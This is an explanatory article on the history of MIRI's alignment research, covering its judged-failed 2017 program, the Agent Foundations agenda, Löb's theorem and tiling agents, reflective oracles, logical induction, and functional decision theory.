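# How MIRI concluded that its own foundational alignment research had failed

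## What MIRI set out to do, and which of its programs was judged a failure

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit, based for most of its history in Berkeley, California, that spent about a decade trying to work out the theory needed to build a smarter-than-human AI that does what its makers intend. In December 2020 its leaders said that a research program they had begun in 2017, most of it unpublished, had largely failed. In June 2024 MIRI parted with the team behind an older and better-known program, Agent Foundations, because its leaders no longer expected such work to produce useful results in time. The two programs shared people and a purpose but differed in method, and MIRI gave different reasons for turning away from each, though people often treat the two decisions as one admission about one body of theory.

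Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Researchers are mostly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. They call their estimates of when someone will build AGI "timelines". Timelines matter because a theory of alignment is of little use if it comes after the systems it was meant for.

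### An institute that changed its plans several times

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what he then called the Friendly AI problem. From about 2006 to 2012, the staff mostly built communities concerned with existential risk and clear reasoning. Mathematical research became the main focus in 2013, and an engineering-heavy program replaced it from 2017 to 2020. After two years of looking for better plans, MIRI made policy and public communication its priority in 2023, aiming for an international halt to progress toward smarter-than-human AI.

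Nate Soares contributed to nearly all of the research. He co-wrote the 2014 agenda, supplied some of the ideas for the 2017 program and later wrote the verdict on it. He was executive director from 2015 to 2023, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an independent wiki, and Malo Bourgon then became chief executive.

### Why theory was to come before engineering

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out three challenges: creating an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying beneficial goals formally, and ensuring that the agent helps its programmers correct the mistakes they will inevitably make in early versions. They called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, which requires more than obeying its makers.

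Soares and Fallenstein did not think that testing could settle whether a system was aligned. Their example was a genetic algorithm (a program that improves designs by mutation and selection) meant to design an oscillator. It instead turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced that solution. A system more intelligent than its programmers could find many more such solutions, some of them catastrophic, so they wanted a formal account of why anyone should expect the system to behave well outside the test environment. Such an account needs a precise statement of the problem the system is meant to solve and an explanation of why this particular system solves it. The explanation had to wait for practical designs, but they argued that theorists could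 already work on stating the problem.

Soares and Fallenstein used chess as a model for what that work might look like. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised player that searches the tree of possible moves and works backwards from the outcomes. The full tree is far too large to build, but without the idea of the tree it is hard to explain why any practical shortcut should work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess. They conceded that in many fields application came before theory. They claimed only that certain theoretical insights must come first in safety-critical uses, where mistakes can kill people.

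MIRI calls this kind of research deconfusion. It aims to produce concepts clear enough to reason with, rather than a working system. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Soares described the goal as being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He wrote that at ten he could only rearrange his confusions about infinity, and that the best mathematicians of 1700 could do no better. By twenty he could think about it coherently, because later mathematicians had worked out the concepts and passed them on. Similarly, Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with his intuitions about electromagnetism before James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations that other people could use.

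Soares also gave an example closer to AI, the chess and Go programs Deep Blue and AlphaGo. It seems clear that neither would become dangerous however much computing power it had, because each reasons about a board and not about the world. But Soares could not coherently explain what it means for a system to reason about the world, which ancient hunter-gatherers did even with badly mistaken ideas about what the world contains. He took this as a sign that researchers could not yet state part of the alignment problem precisely.

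Soares worried that this kind of confusion would not stop people from building AGI. Evolution produced human intelligence without any model of how intelligence works, and humans use birth control even though evolution selected their ancestors for having descendants. Gradient descent, the training method behind modern AI, adjusts a network's numbers step by step to reduce its error. It too might produce a highly capable system whose internal aims differ from the ones its trainers selected for, without the trainers needing to understand the system.

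### The rocket analogy

Yudkowsky put the same concern into a fictional dialogue, *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, which MIRI published in 2018. It takes place in a world with aircraft but no calculus or Newtonian mechanics. Alfonso assumes that a pilot can point a spaceplane at the Moon and correct the course on the way. Beth, who works for the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, replies that nobody knows how to plot any path from the Earth to the Moon, and that the real path may not involve pointing the nose at the Moon.

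Beth's institute studies an ideal cannon on a perfectly spherical Earth with no atmosphere. It is trying to find the angle and speed at which a cannonball would keep circling without hitting the ground. Alfonso objects that nobody will reach the Moon by cannon, and Beth agrees. She picked cannons because mathematicians already know how to describe a cannonball's flight exactly. She finds it alarming that nobody can answer her question, because anyone able to plot a real Moon landing would find it easy. She tells Alfonso more than once that he is drawing "much too straight a line" from the mathematics to future rocket designs.

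Beth calls the cannonball question the "tiling positions" problem, a play on MIRI's tiling agents problem, which is about whether an agent can trust successors that reason as it does. Her "logical undiscreteness" stands for logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not had time to compute.

The case for theory first depends on two features of Beth's world. First, aiming a rocket takes knowledge that launching one does not. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, which also presents the analogy from MIRI's side, makes the same point. Second, Beth suspects that steering fins stop working at high altitude, so a rocket badly off course cannot recover. If AI resembles this, engineers could build AGI without learning how to aim it, and discover their mistake too late to correct it. Alfonso's approach looks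 much more reasonable if building AGI teaches engineers most of what they need for aiming it, or if they can fix errors as they go. The dialogue shows what MIRI believed but gives no evidence about which of these is true of AI.

Even complete success in MIRI's research would have left a great deal of work for others. *An extended rocket alignment analogy*, a later reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that Newtonian mechanics was useful for reaching the Moon but points out that it was far from sufficient, because engineers faced numerous other problems, many of them at least as hard. Beth could agree, since she promises only an incremental step.

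Soares wrote that MIRI's research was meant to give future developers a clear view of the problem, not to tell anyone directly how to build an aligned AGI. He added that machine-learning researchers were not using MIRI's theories and were not supposed to. Critics therefore cannot count the lack of practical applications as a failure, but outsiders also have little to help them recognise a success. Soares admitted that readers would have to judge the progress mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

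### Agent Foundations

Agent Foundations is MIRI's mathematical program on how an idealised agent should reason, decide and accept correction. When MIRI released the agenda in December 2014 it had another title, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, and six supporting papers, as recorded in MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The papers covered the following topics:

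- realistic world-models, for an agent that is itself part of the world it is learning about;
- decision theory, the study of idealised procedures for choosing;
- logical uncertainty;
- Vingean reflection, or how to reason reliably about agents more intelligent than oneself;
- corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets its operators correct it or shut it down and does not work against them;
- value learning, or how a system could learn what to value when nobody can write it down.

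By 2018 MIRI's researchers described much of this as embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, smaller than that world, and able to reason about themselves. In most earlier theory, the agent was outside its environment and interacted with it through a clearly defined channel.

Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that people could start on immediately, that few others were studying, that were particularly relevant to alignment, and that nobody could safely hand over to an AI. They thought early AI systems could do some of the later research if people had good reason to trust them, so theorists did not have to solve everything in advance. The priority was whatever a minimal reliable system required. MIRI's leaders later spoke of a minimal aligned AGI, the least capable AGI that could carry out a pivotal act and be aligned well enough to do only that.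 A pivotal act is an action, taken with the help of the first AGI, that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one.

The name "Agent Foundations" dates from 2016, when MIRI needed to tell its 2014 agenda apart from a new one, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", which the researcher Jessica Taylor led. MIRI (2016) announced that it would split its time between the two. Taylor's agenda was separate from the program that MIRI's leaders gave up on in 2020.

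### The 2017 program

On 30 April 2017, MIRI (2017) published a strategy update and an advertisement for software engineers. MIRI later called 2017 a big transitional year, in which it took on projects that relied much more on hands-on programming.

The new directions grew out of ideas from Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. The most ambitious was to find new low-level foundations for optimisation, as broadly applicable as gradient descent but transparent and alignable from the start. The researchers also looked for parts of cognition that people could inspect and understand as cognition, and ran experiments on deeper alignment problems than others had put into software. They wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. Soares admitted that the work would not soon produce systems that could do tasks such as sorting pictures of cats.

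The new program was attractive partly because it seemed easier to speed up. Until then, MIRI had known how to speed up its research only by finding a rather unusual kind of mathematician, but Soares believed that good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the new program. He also thought that stating the alignment problem precisely was probably a serial task, because some confusions cannot clear up until others have. More engineers might shorten each step, but the work would still need some serial research time, which is the calendar time that steps done in sequence take however many people work on them.

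Outsiders saw little of the result because MIRI announced in 2018 that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning it would keep results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them.

| | Agent Foundations | The 2017 program |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Main focus from 2013; agenda in December 2014; team at MIRI until the end of June 2024 | Main focus from 2017 to 2020 |
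| Aim | A mathematical understanding of how an idealised agent should reason, decide and accept correction | Transparent, alignable foundations for AI, as an alternative to gradient descent |
| Methods | Definitions, proofs and thought experiments | Software experiments alongside theory, with much of the code in Haskell |
| People | Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky; later Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and others | Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, with newly hired engineers |
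| Publicity | Papers and online write-ups, with some internal work | Nondisclosed-by-default; technical details internal |
| Verdict | June 2024: significant results unlikely in time | December 2020: "largely failed" |

### What the 2020 announcement covered

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Bourgon, then chief operating officer, quoted Soares's judgement that the project had "largely failed". Both applied that judgement to the research directions begun in 2017. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) has the same scope, describing a scaling back of the work in the 2018 update. Bourgon also named the public research from 2020 that MIRI found most interesting: Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents that does not assume a fixed boundary between agent and environment, and infra-Bayesianism, a framework by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel for reasoning when the truth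 may lie outside all of one's hypotheses. Both are part of Agent Foundations, which suggests that MIRI had not abandoned that program.

Some readers got the opposite impression. On LessWrong, the question *What are some alternative approaches to agent foundations* assumed that MIRI had given up on its main approach. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied that the institute was still pursuing agent foundations and embedded agency, and was scaling back only the newer directions. The person who asked explained that they had meant "agent foundations" broadly, as any attempt at a foundational understanding of agency, and reworded the question.

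The broad reading has some support. Soares had written in 2018 that the new work approached "the same sort of problem" from new angles, and that anyone uninterested in MIRI's earlier theories would probably not care for the new work either. While concentrating on the new research, he had also accidentally found a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem. The failure of the 2017 program is therefore some evidence about MIRI's general approach, including deconfusion. It is much weaker evidence about the particular theorems and open problems of Agent Foundations, which other people went on studying with other methods.

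MIRI made its decision on Agent Foundations three and a half years later. *MIRI updates*, its June 2024 newsletter, explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes", given how fast AI capabilities were advancing. It also praised the team's research.

At least one MIRI employee later judged the two efforts separately. Commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* in a personal capacity, the employee called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that a "2020/2021" research push was the right bet but produced essentially nothing. Those dates don't fit the 2017 program well, so the employee may have meant a later project.

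## 2013 to 2018: can a reasoner trust itself and assign odds to mathematics?

Some of MIRI's best-known theorems came from work on Vingean reflection and logical uncertainty, two of the six topics in the 2014 agenda. Both topics start from the fact that no real reasoner can work out everything that follows from what it knows. An AI that designs a more capable successor cannot foresee each of the successor's choices, so it needs some general reason to trust them. A mathematician may have to bet on a conjecture before proving or disproving it, and wants sensible odds.

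### Löb's theorem

The trouble with self-trust comes from a theorem the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. A formal theory T is a list of axioms together with rules for deriving theorems from them. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the whole numbers. A proof in T is a finite string of symbols, which can be encoded as a number, so some sentences of arithmetic amount to claims about what T can prove. The notation T ⊢ φ means that T proves the sentence φ, and □φ is the arithmetical sentence "there is a proof of φ in T".

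People who use T generally believe that whatever it proves is true. In symbols, they accept □φ → φ for every φ. These sentences look so harmless that one might expect T to prove all of them, but Löb's theorem rules that out:

> If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

T can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" only when T can prove φ. The argument uses a sentence ψ that refers to its own provability. Such sentences exist in any theory as strong as PA.

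1. Choose ψ so that T proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).
2. Suppose that ψ has a proof. Then □ψ → φ has a proof too, and so does □ψ, because T can verify any particular proof of ψ. Together they give a proof of φ. All of this reasoning fits inside T, so T ⊢ □ψ → □φ.
3. Now add the assumption that T ⊢ □φ → φ. It follows that T ⊢ □ψ → φ.
4. By the choice of ψ, the sentence □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T ⊢ ψ. But then T ⊢ □ψ, and step 3 gives T ⊢ φ.

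For example, if φ is 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that T is consistent, i.e. that it never proves 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Why an agent cannot approve its equal

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, worked out what this means for an AI that rewrites itself or builds other AIs. They modelled agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the design repeats across generations like tiles on a floor. They refined the work at a MIRI workshop in November 2012, with help from Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano, and at another in April 2013.

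The simplest agent of this kind has a goal G and takes an action only after proving in T that the action achieves G. Suppose it is considering building a successor with the same goal, theory and rule, but more computing power. It must first prove that the successor's actions will achieve G.

1. The agent can read the successor's program. It can therefore prove that the successor will take an action b only after finding a proof in T that b achieves G, or □(b achieves G).
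2. The agent needs to conclude that b really does achieve G.
3. To get there it needs the sentence □(b achieves G) → (b achieves G).
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves that sentence only if T already proves that b achieves G.

So the agent has to check the successor's possible actions one by one. Some of these actions would not achieve G. If T is sound, the successor will never take them, but the agent cannot prove this from general principles, because that would require proving that T has no false theorems of a certain kind. The agent could run the successor's whole search itself, but then it would not need a successor.

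MIRI's researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. It applies even when the "successor" is the same agent tomorrow, so an agent like this cannot justify leaving its own decision rule in place overnight. (Löb's theorem also causes trouble within a single decision, where an agent can find a spurious proof that a good action would turn out badly.)

### Trust that runs out after n steps

One way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory than its parent's. Let T₀ be PA, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. Let T₂ be T₁ plus the same axioms about T₁, and so on. Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about its own proofs, but T₁ can still prove that T₀ is trustworthy.

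An agent that uses T₃ can now approve a successor that uses T₂. It proves, as before, that the successor takes b only after finding a proof in T₂ that b achieves G. T₃ now has an axiom for the missing step, from "T₂ proves it" to "it is true". The T₂ agent can approve a T₁ agent in the same way, and the T₁ agent can approve a T₀ agent, but the T₀ agent can't approve any successor. An agent that starts with Tₙ can therefore have at most n generations of descendants.

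Choosing a larger n only postpones this. A line of agents that started at n = 1,000,000 and rewrote itself a thousand times a second would reach T₀ in under 17 minutes. Each generation can also prove less than the one before, which is the wrong direction for an AI that is supposed to be improving itself. For example, T₁ proves that PA is consistent and T₀ does not, so a T₀ agent might have to reject an action that its parent could have justified.

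The work on proof-based agents therefore produced an exact statement of the obstacle and a way around it that works for a fixed number of generations. Its relevance to real AI was much less clear, since practical systems act on uncertain estimates and hardly ever on proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. But Armstrong did not prove that such agents would approve successors like themselves.

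### Reflective oracles

Agents that try to predict each other run into a similar paradox. In the game Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the first player wins if the choices match while the second wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that predict each other perfectly from their code, one of them will always want to switch. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the contradiction with an oracle, a hypothetical device that programs can consult. A program can ask it whether some program M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, even if M consults the same oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. Suppose a program asks whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then does the opposite. The oracle can answer yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 half the time, which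 is consistent. The paper uses a fixed-point theorem to prove that an oracle of this kind exists for all programs at once. With it, an agent can treat other agents as ordinary parts of its world, and agents that use it to maximise expected utility will play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

No ordinary program can replace the oracle. If one could, another program could calculate the oracle's odds on its own output and then always produce the less likely output, and randomness would no longer help. The best available substitute is a limit-computable oracle, which a program can approximate with guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, though nobody can tell when they have settled. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), a later paper in this line, notes that some reflective oracles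 are limit-computable and others are not. It also concedes that the theory depends on all players using the same oracle, an assumption that is hard to justify. Fallenstein and colleagues, who never offered their agents as a design, thought that an ideal agent inside its world might help researchers see which features of real agents come from limited computing power and which come from being part of the environment.

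### Why ordinary probability does not work for mathematics

A successor's actions depend partly on what its program computes, which is a mathematical fact. An agent that reasons with probabilities therefore needs to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, and standard probability theory provides no way to do this. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explained why with the example of a computer whose program you know. You might be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss you didn't see, in which case you have to look at the coin. You might also be unsure because the program calculates a distant digit of π that you haven't worked out, though you could do so just by thinking.

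Probability theory works well for the coin, but it assumes that a reasoner has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows. One law of probability is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it follows from any premise, including 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone who obeys the law perfectly must then be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, and so must already know the digit.

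The usual argument for the laws of probability has the same flaw. If your beliefs violate them, a bookmaker can offer you a "Dutch book", a set of bets that each look fair to you but together guarantee you a loss. But a bookmaker can also do this by knowing a theorem that you do not, so nobody can be safe from every Dutch book without knowing all of mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore asked only for safety from betting strategies that someone could compute reasonably quickly.

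### The logical induction criterion

Imagine a slow but reliable source of theorems, such as a community of mathematicians who post machine-checked proofs to a database. Let Dₙ be the set of theorems in the database by day n. In the main example, Dₙ contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

A market runs alongside the database. Each day a reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence, and must buy or sell shares at that price. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The price on day n, written ℙₙ(φ), is the reasoner's probability for φ, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75 percent.

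Traders are programs that place orders based on the prices so far. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to produce its orders for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³, which rules out exponential growth.

It is harder to define what it means to beat this market, because some sentences never get a proof or a refutation and their shares never pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings in every "world" that the database has not yet ruled out, where a world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. A trader exploits the market if the set

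> { value in world W of all trades up to day n : n ≥ 1, W not ruled out by Dₙ }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader never risks more than some fixed amount, and its possible winnings grow for ever.

For example, suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof reaches the database on day 10, the trader has risked $5 at most. From then on, every new share costs 50 cents and is worth $1, so the trader's total profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit.

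A trader can also profit from sentences that never pay out. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents each and ten in ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in all. Once "φ or ψ" is in the database, at least one set of ten shares is worth $10 in every remaining world. The trader is therefore at least $5 ahead, even though no proof in PA will ever show which set it is.

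The criterion itself is now short. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

This would be impossible to satisfy without one further condition, that each trader's orders vary continuously with the prices. Let χ be the sentence "χ is true exactly when its price is below 50 cents". Traders should buy χ if its price is below 50 cents, since it is then true, and sell it otherwise, since it is then false. A trader that switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would therefore make money at any price. The condition rules out such a trader, because a trader whose orders vary continuously and that buys at one price and sells at another must do nothing at some price in between. This amounts to letting traders see prices only to finite precision.

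Garrabrant and colleagues used that in-between price to build a logical inductor. For any single trader, they could find prices at which the trader would not want to trade. They listed all the efficiently computable traders and combined them into one "supertrader" that takes more of them into account each day. They then set each day's prices so that the supertrader would not want to trade. They proved that this procedure is computable and works for every deductive process.

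### A far digit of pi

Garrabrant and colleagues use claims about digits of π that are much too distant to calculate in time. They choose the positions with the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that even its early values are astronomically large. The claim sₙ is that the digit at position Ack(n, n) is a 7. Writing sₙ down is quick, but checking it may take longer than the age of the universe.

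Suppose the market keeps pricing these claims at 15 cents. A trader sells one share, waits until the database settles the claim, and then sells a share in a later one. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, a thousand sales bring in $150 and cost about $100 in payouts, for a profit of about $50. An unlucky run of 7s at the start can cause only a limited loss, and the profit then grows forever. If the price were 6 cents, the trader would buy instead, paying $60 for a thousand shares that would pay out about $100.

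The market can't keep making either mistake, so its price for sₙ on day n must approach 10 cents. Once someone calculates a particular digit, the price of the claim about it moves to $0 or $1. The result assumes that the digits selected by any quick method look random, even if the method uses the market's own prices. Mathematicians widely believe something like this about π but have not proved it.

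### What a logical inductor guarantees

The main theorems all use the same kind of argument. If the prices lacked some desirable property, an efficient trader could make money from the flaw, which would contradict the condition that no efficient trader can do so.

The simplest case is convergence, which means that the price of every sentence eventually settles. If a price swung forever between, say, 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low, sell high and make 20 cents on every swing.

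The final prices are also coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability. Theorems end at 1, contradictions end at 0, and if φ implies ψ, then ψ ends at least as high as φ. Coherence alone was not new, since Demski had published an algorithm with the same property in 2012. It is also easy to get theorems right eventually by giving every sentence probability 0 until a proof turns up.

The theorem about timely learning is more impressive. If a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on can be written down efficiently, then ℙₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, however hard the theorems are to prove. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Running the program on input n would prove the claim for that n, but might take far longer than n days. For large enough n, a logical inductor will give the claim a high probability by day n, and its lead over the database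 can grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

A logical inductor can trust its own reasoning despite Löb's theorem because that trust consists of approximate odds, whereas the agents of 2013 needed proofs. An inductor over PA cannot prove that PA is consistent. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability on day n that PA has no contradiction with a proof of up to f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n grows. Its probability that PA is consistent without any limit on proof length does not reach 1. The inductor also learns what its current probabilities are, and learns to trust its future probabilities more than its present ones. Roughly, conditional on its future probability for a sentence φ being above 90 percent,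 its current probability for φ is about 90 percent or more. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a short version of the work, call this strong trust in its own reasoning.

The longer paper lists 17 properties that researchers had wanted from a reasoner about mathematics, some of them since the 1950s or earlier. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to have two of these, computability and resistance to efficient exploitation, and showed that ten more followed. This is good evidence that the criterion captures something real about reasoning, because a definition made up for one purpose would not usually imply so many other desired properties. One of the missing properties is that a reasoner who checks more and more cases of a universal claim becomes certain of it in the end. No computable method with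 coherent final beliefs can have this property.

### What a real system would still need

Running time is the most obvious problem. Garrabrant and colleagues write that their algorithm does not use its resources efficiently, and they call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". A cleverer version could not run in polynomial time either, because the traders can run in polynomial time too. A trader could exploit such an inductor by calculating the day's price of a sentence like χ in advance, then buying or selling accordingly. The definition allows a faster inductor that is safe only against weaker traders, but it would learn fewer patterns.

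Besides being slow, a logical inductor may not become accurate soon enough to be useful. Learning in a "timely manner" means that for any margin of error, there is some day N after which the price of φₙ on day n is always within that margin, but the definition puts no limit on N. A logical inductor could give absurd prices for a trillion days and still satisfy every theorem. The paper gives a small example in which the inductor hasn't yet learned how the word "and" works for two particular sentences. On day 17, it might give "φ and ψ" a probability of 12 percent and ψ alone a probability of 1 percent. The usual formula would then make the probability of φ given ψ 1,200 percent. Theorems about what happens eventually are therefore very little help to an engineer deciding whether to trust a system this year.

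The algorithm also doesn't identify which facts are worth thinking about. An agent choosing between two bridge designs should spend its time calculating whether either will fall down, but a logical inductor spreads its effort over all of mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues state that it is not a decision-making algorithm. This also limits how much logical induction helped with the older problem of trusting a successor. The theorems cover only trust in one's own future beliefs, while trusting a successor also requires trusting its actions.

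### What MIRI claimed for it

MIRI's own claims for logical induction in 2018 were modest. Soares called it "an interesting hint" about why people use words like "probably" in mathematics, not a full answer. He quoted Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, who said that it had only a moderate amount of mathematics and "no practical engineering at all". She said MIRI had nonetheless checked, "paranoidly", that it was not dangerous before releasing it.

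Soares valued a change in what MIRI's researchers could write down more than any particular theorem. A few years earlier, he wrote, they had no theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts even in principle, and now they had one. His claim depends heavily on the word "sensible", because Demski's algorithm already assigned probabilities that were coherent in the end. The advance was still real, because earlier methods gave no comparable guarantee that probabilities would become reasonable before the proofs were found. Soares also apologised that his academic papers explained poorly what had confused him beforehand.

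### The tiling paper that Soares promised

The solution to the original tiling problem that Soares announced in 2018 is harder to assess because he did not describe it. In a footnote he promised a paper that would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and added that he was not putting much time into writing papers.

It is unclear whether the paper ever appeared. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page, which collects the forum's posts on the subject, includes two by Soares, but both are several years older than his announcement. It also includes two posts from around 2018 by a writer called Diffractor, one a preliminary attempt at tiling with probabilities and the other titled "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard". In the abstract of their 2025 paper, Demski and colleagues trace the problem from the proof-based agents of 2013 to Armstrong's remark about probabilities and then to their own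 work, without mentioning a solution by Soares. So if he did solve the original problem, his solution seems to have had little influence on later public research.

Demski and his co-authors study agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory, a theory of choice that MIRI's researchers developed. Their paper came twelve years after Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft, and they describe its tiling results as basic and only sketched.

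## 2010 to 2021: decision theory and agents inside their own world

An agent that trusts its successor's beliefs still needs to know how the successor will act on them, which is a question for decision theory. In most decision theories, an agent works out how well things would go if it took each possible action, then takes the best one. This is hard to define for an embedded agent, because its action is a fact about the world that the agent may be able to predict and that someone else may already have predicted.

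MIRI's work on decision theory goes back at least to 2010, when Yudkowsky wrote the long paper *Timeless Decision Theory*. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) explained that the subject matters for AI because AI systems will often deal with each other, or with their programmers, on the basis of predictions. Programs are easier to copy than brains, and often easier to predict. They also argued that an agent using causal decision theory, one of the two standard theories, would stop using it for future problems of this kind if it could rewrite itself. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants a design that an agent would pass on to its successors.

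### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time puts $1,000,000 in box B if she predicts that the agent will take only box B, and otherwise leaves it empty.

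| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action that would be the best news. If you learned that you were going to take one box, you would be 99 percent sure that box B was full, so the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The expected payoff of taking both boxes is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking one box.

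Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an action only by what it causes, and nothing the agent does now can change whether box B is full. If the probability that box B is full is p, taking only box B is worth p × $1,000,000 on average. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is, so CDT recommends taking both. The predictor can foresee this choice and leave box B empty, so an agent that uses CDT usually leaves with $1,000.

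Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best result. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, which both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same function, even though neither affects the other. Similarly, an accurate predictor must have some model of how the agent decides. When the agent imagines its function returning "two boxes", it should imagine the model returning the same answer, in which case box B is probably empty. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, so FDT recommends taking one box, without requiring any signal to travel back in time.

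EDT and FDT agree here but not in general. Suppose an agent hears a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. She sends the agent a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent will refuse. EDT recommends paying, because anyone who receives the letter and pays has no termites. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing, because paying doesn't get rid of termites.

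In another case, FDT does better than both CDT and EDT. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers it a lift to the city if it will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can detect lies with 99 percent accuracy. Once the agent is in the city, both theories give it no reason to pay. An agent that uses either theory and knows this cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves it behind. An FDT agent would pay, so it usually gets the lift.

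### Refusing to pay a blackmailer

FDT also has implications that many people find hard to accept. Suppose a blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent sends her $1,000. She cannot stop the program once it is running. Publication would hurt her as well, so she runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, she wrongly predicts payment 0.09 percent of the time. An agent that always pays will always be blackmailed and lose $1,000. An agent that always refuses will be blackmailed only when she makes a mistake, and will lose $900 on average. FDT therefore recommends refusing. If her error rate were above 0.1 percent, it would recommend paying.

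An agent that has just received the letter knows that it will refuse, so it knows that the blackmailer has made one of her rare mistakes. Paying would lose it $1,000 and refusing would lose it $1,000,000, yet FDT tells it to refuse. A critic can grant that being the kind of agent that refuses was useful before the letter arrived, but still object that this agent would now be better off paying. Defenders of CDT such as Allan Gibbard, William Harper and David Lewis had already argued that problems like Newcomb's unfairly punish rational behaviour.

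Yudkowsky and Soares reply that agents using CDT or EDT would pay for a chance to commit in advance to refusing. They argue that if making that commitment is rational, so is acting as though one had made it. They also consider Newcomb's problem fair, because the predictor responds to what the agent does and not to how it decides. They knew of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival, but they had no formal definition of "fair", so this claim depends on examples.

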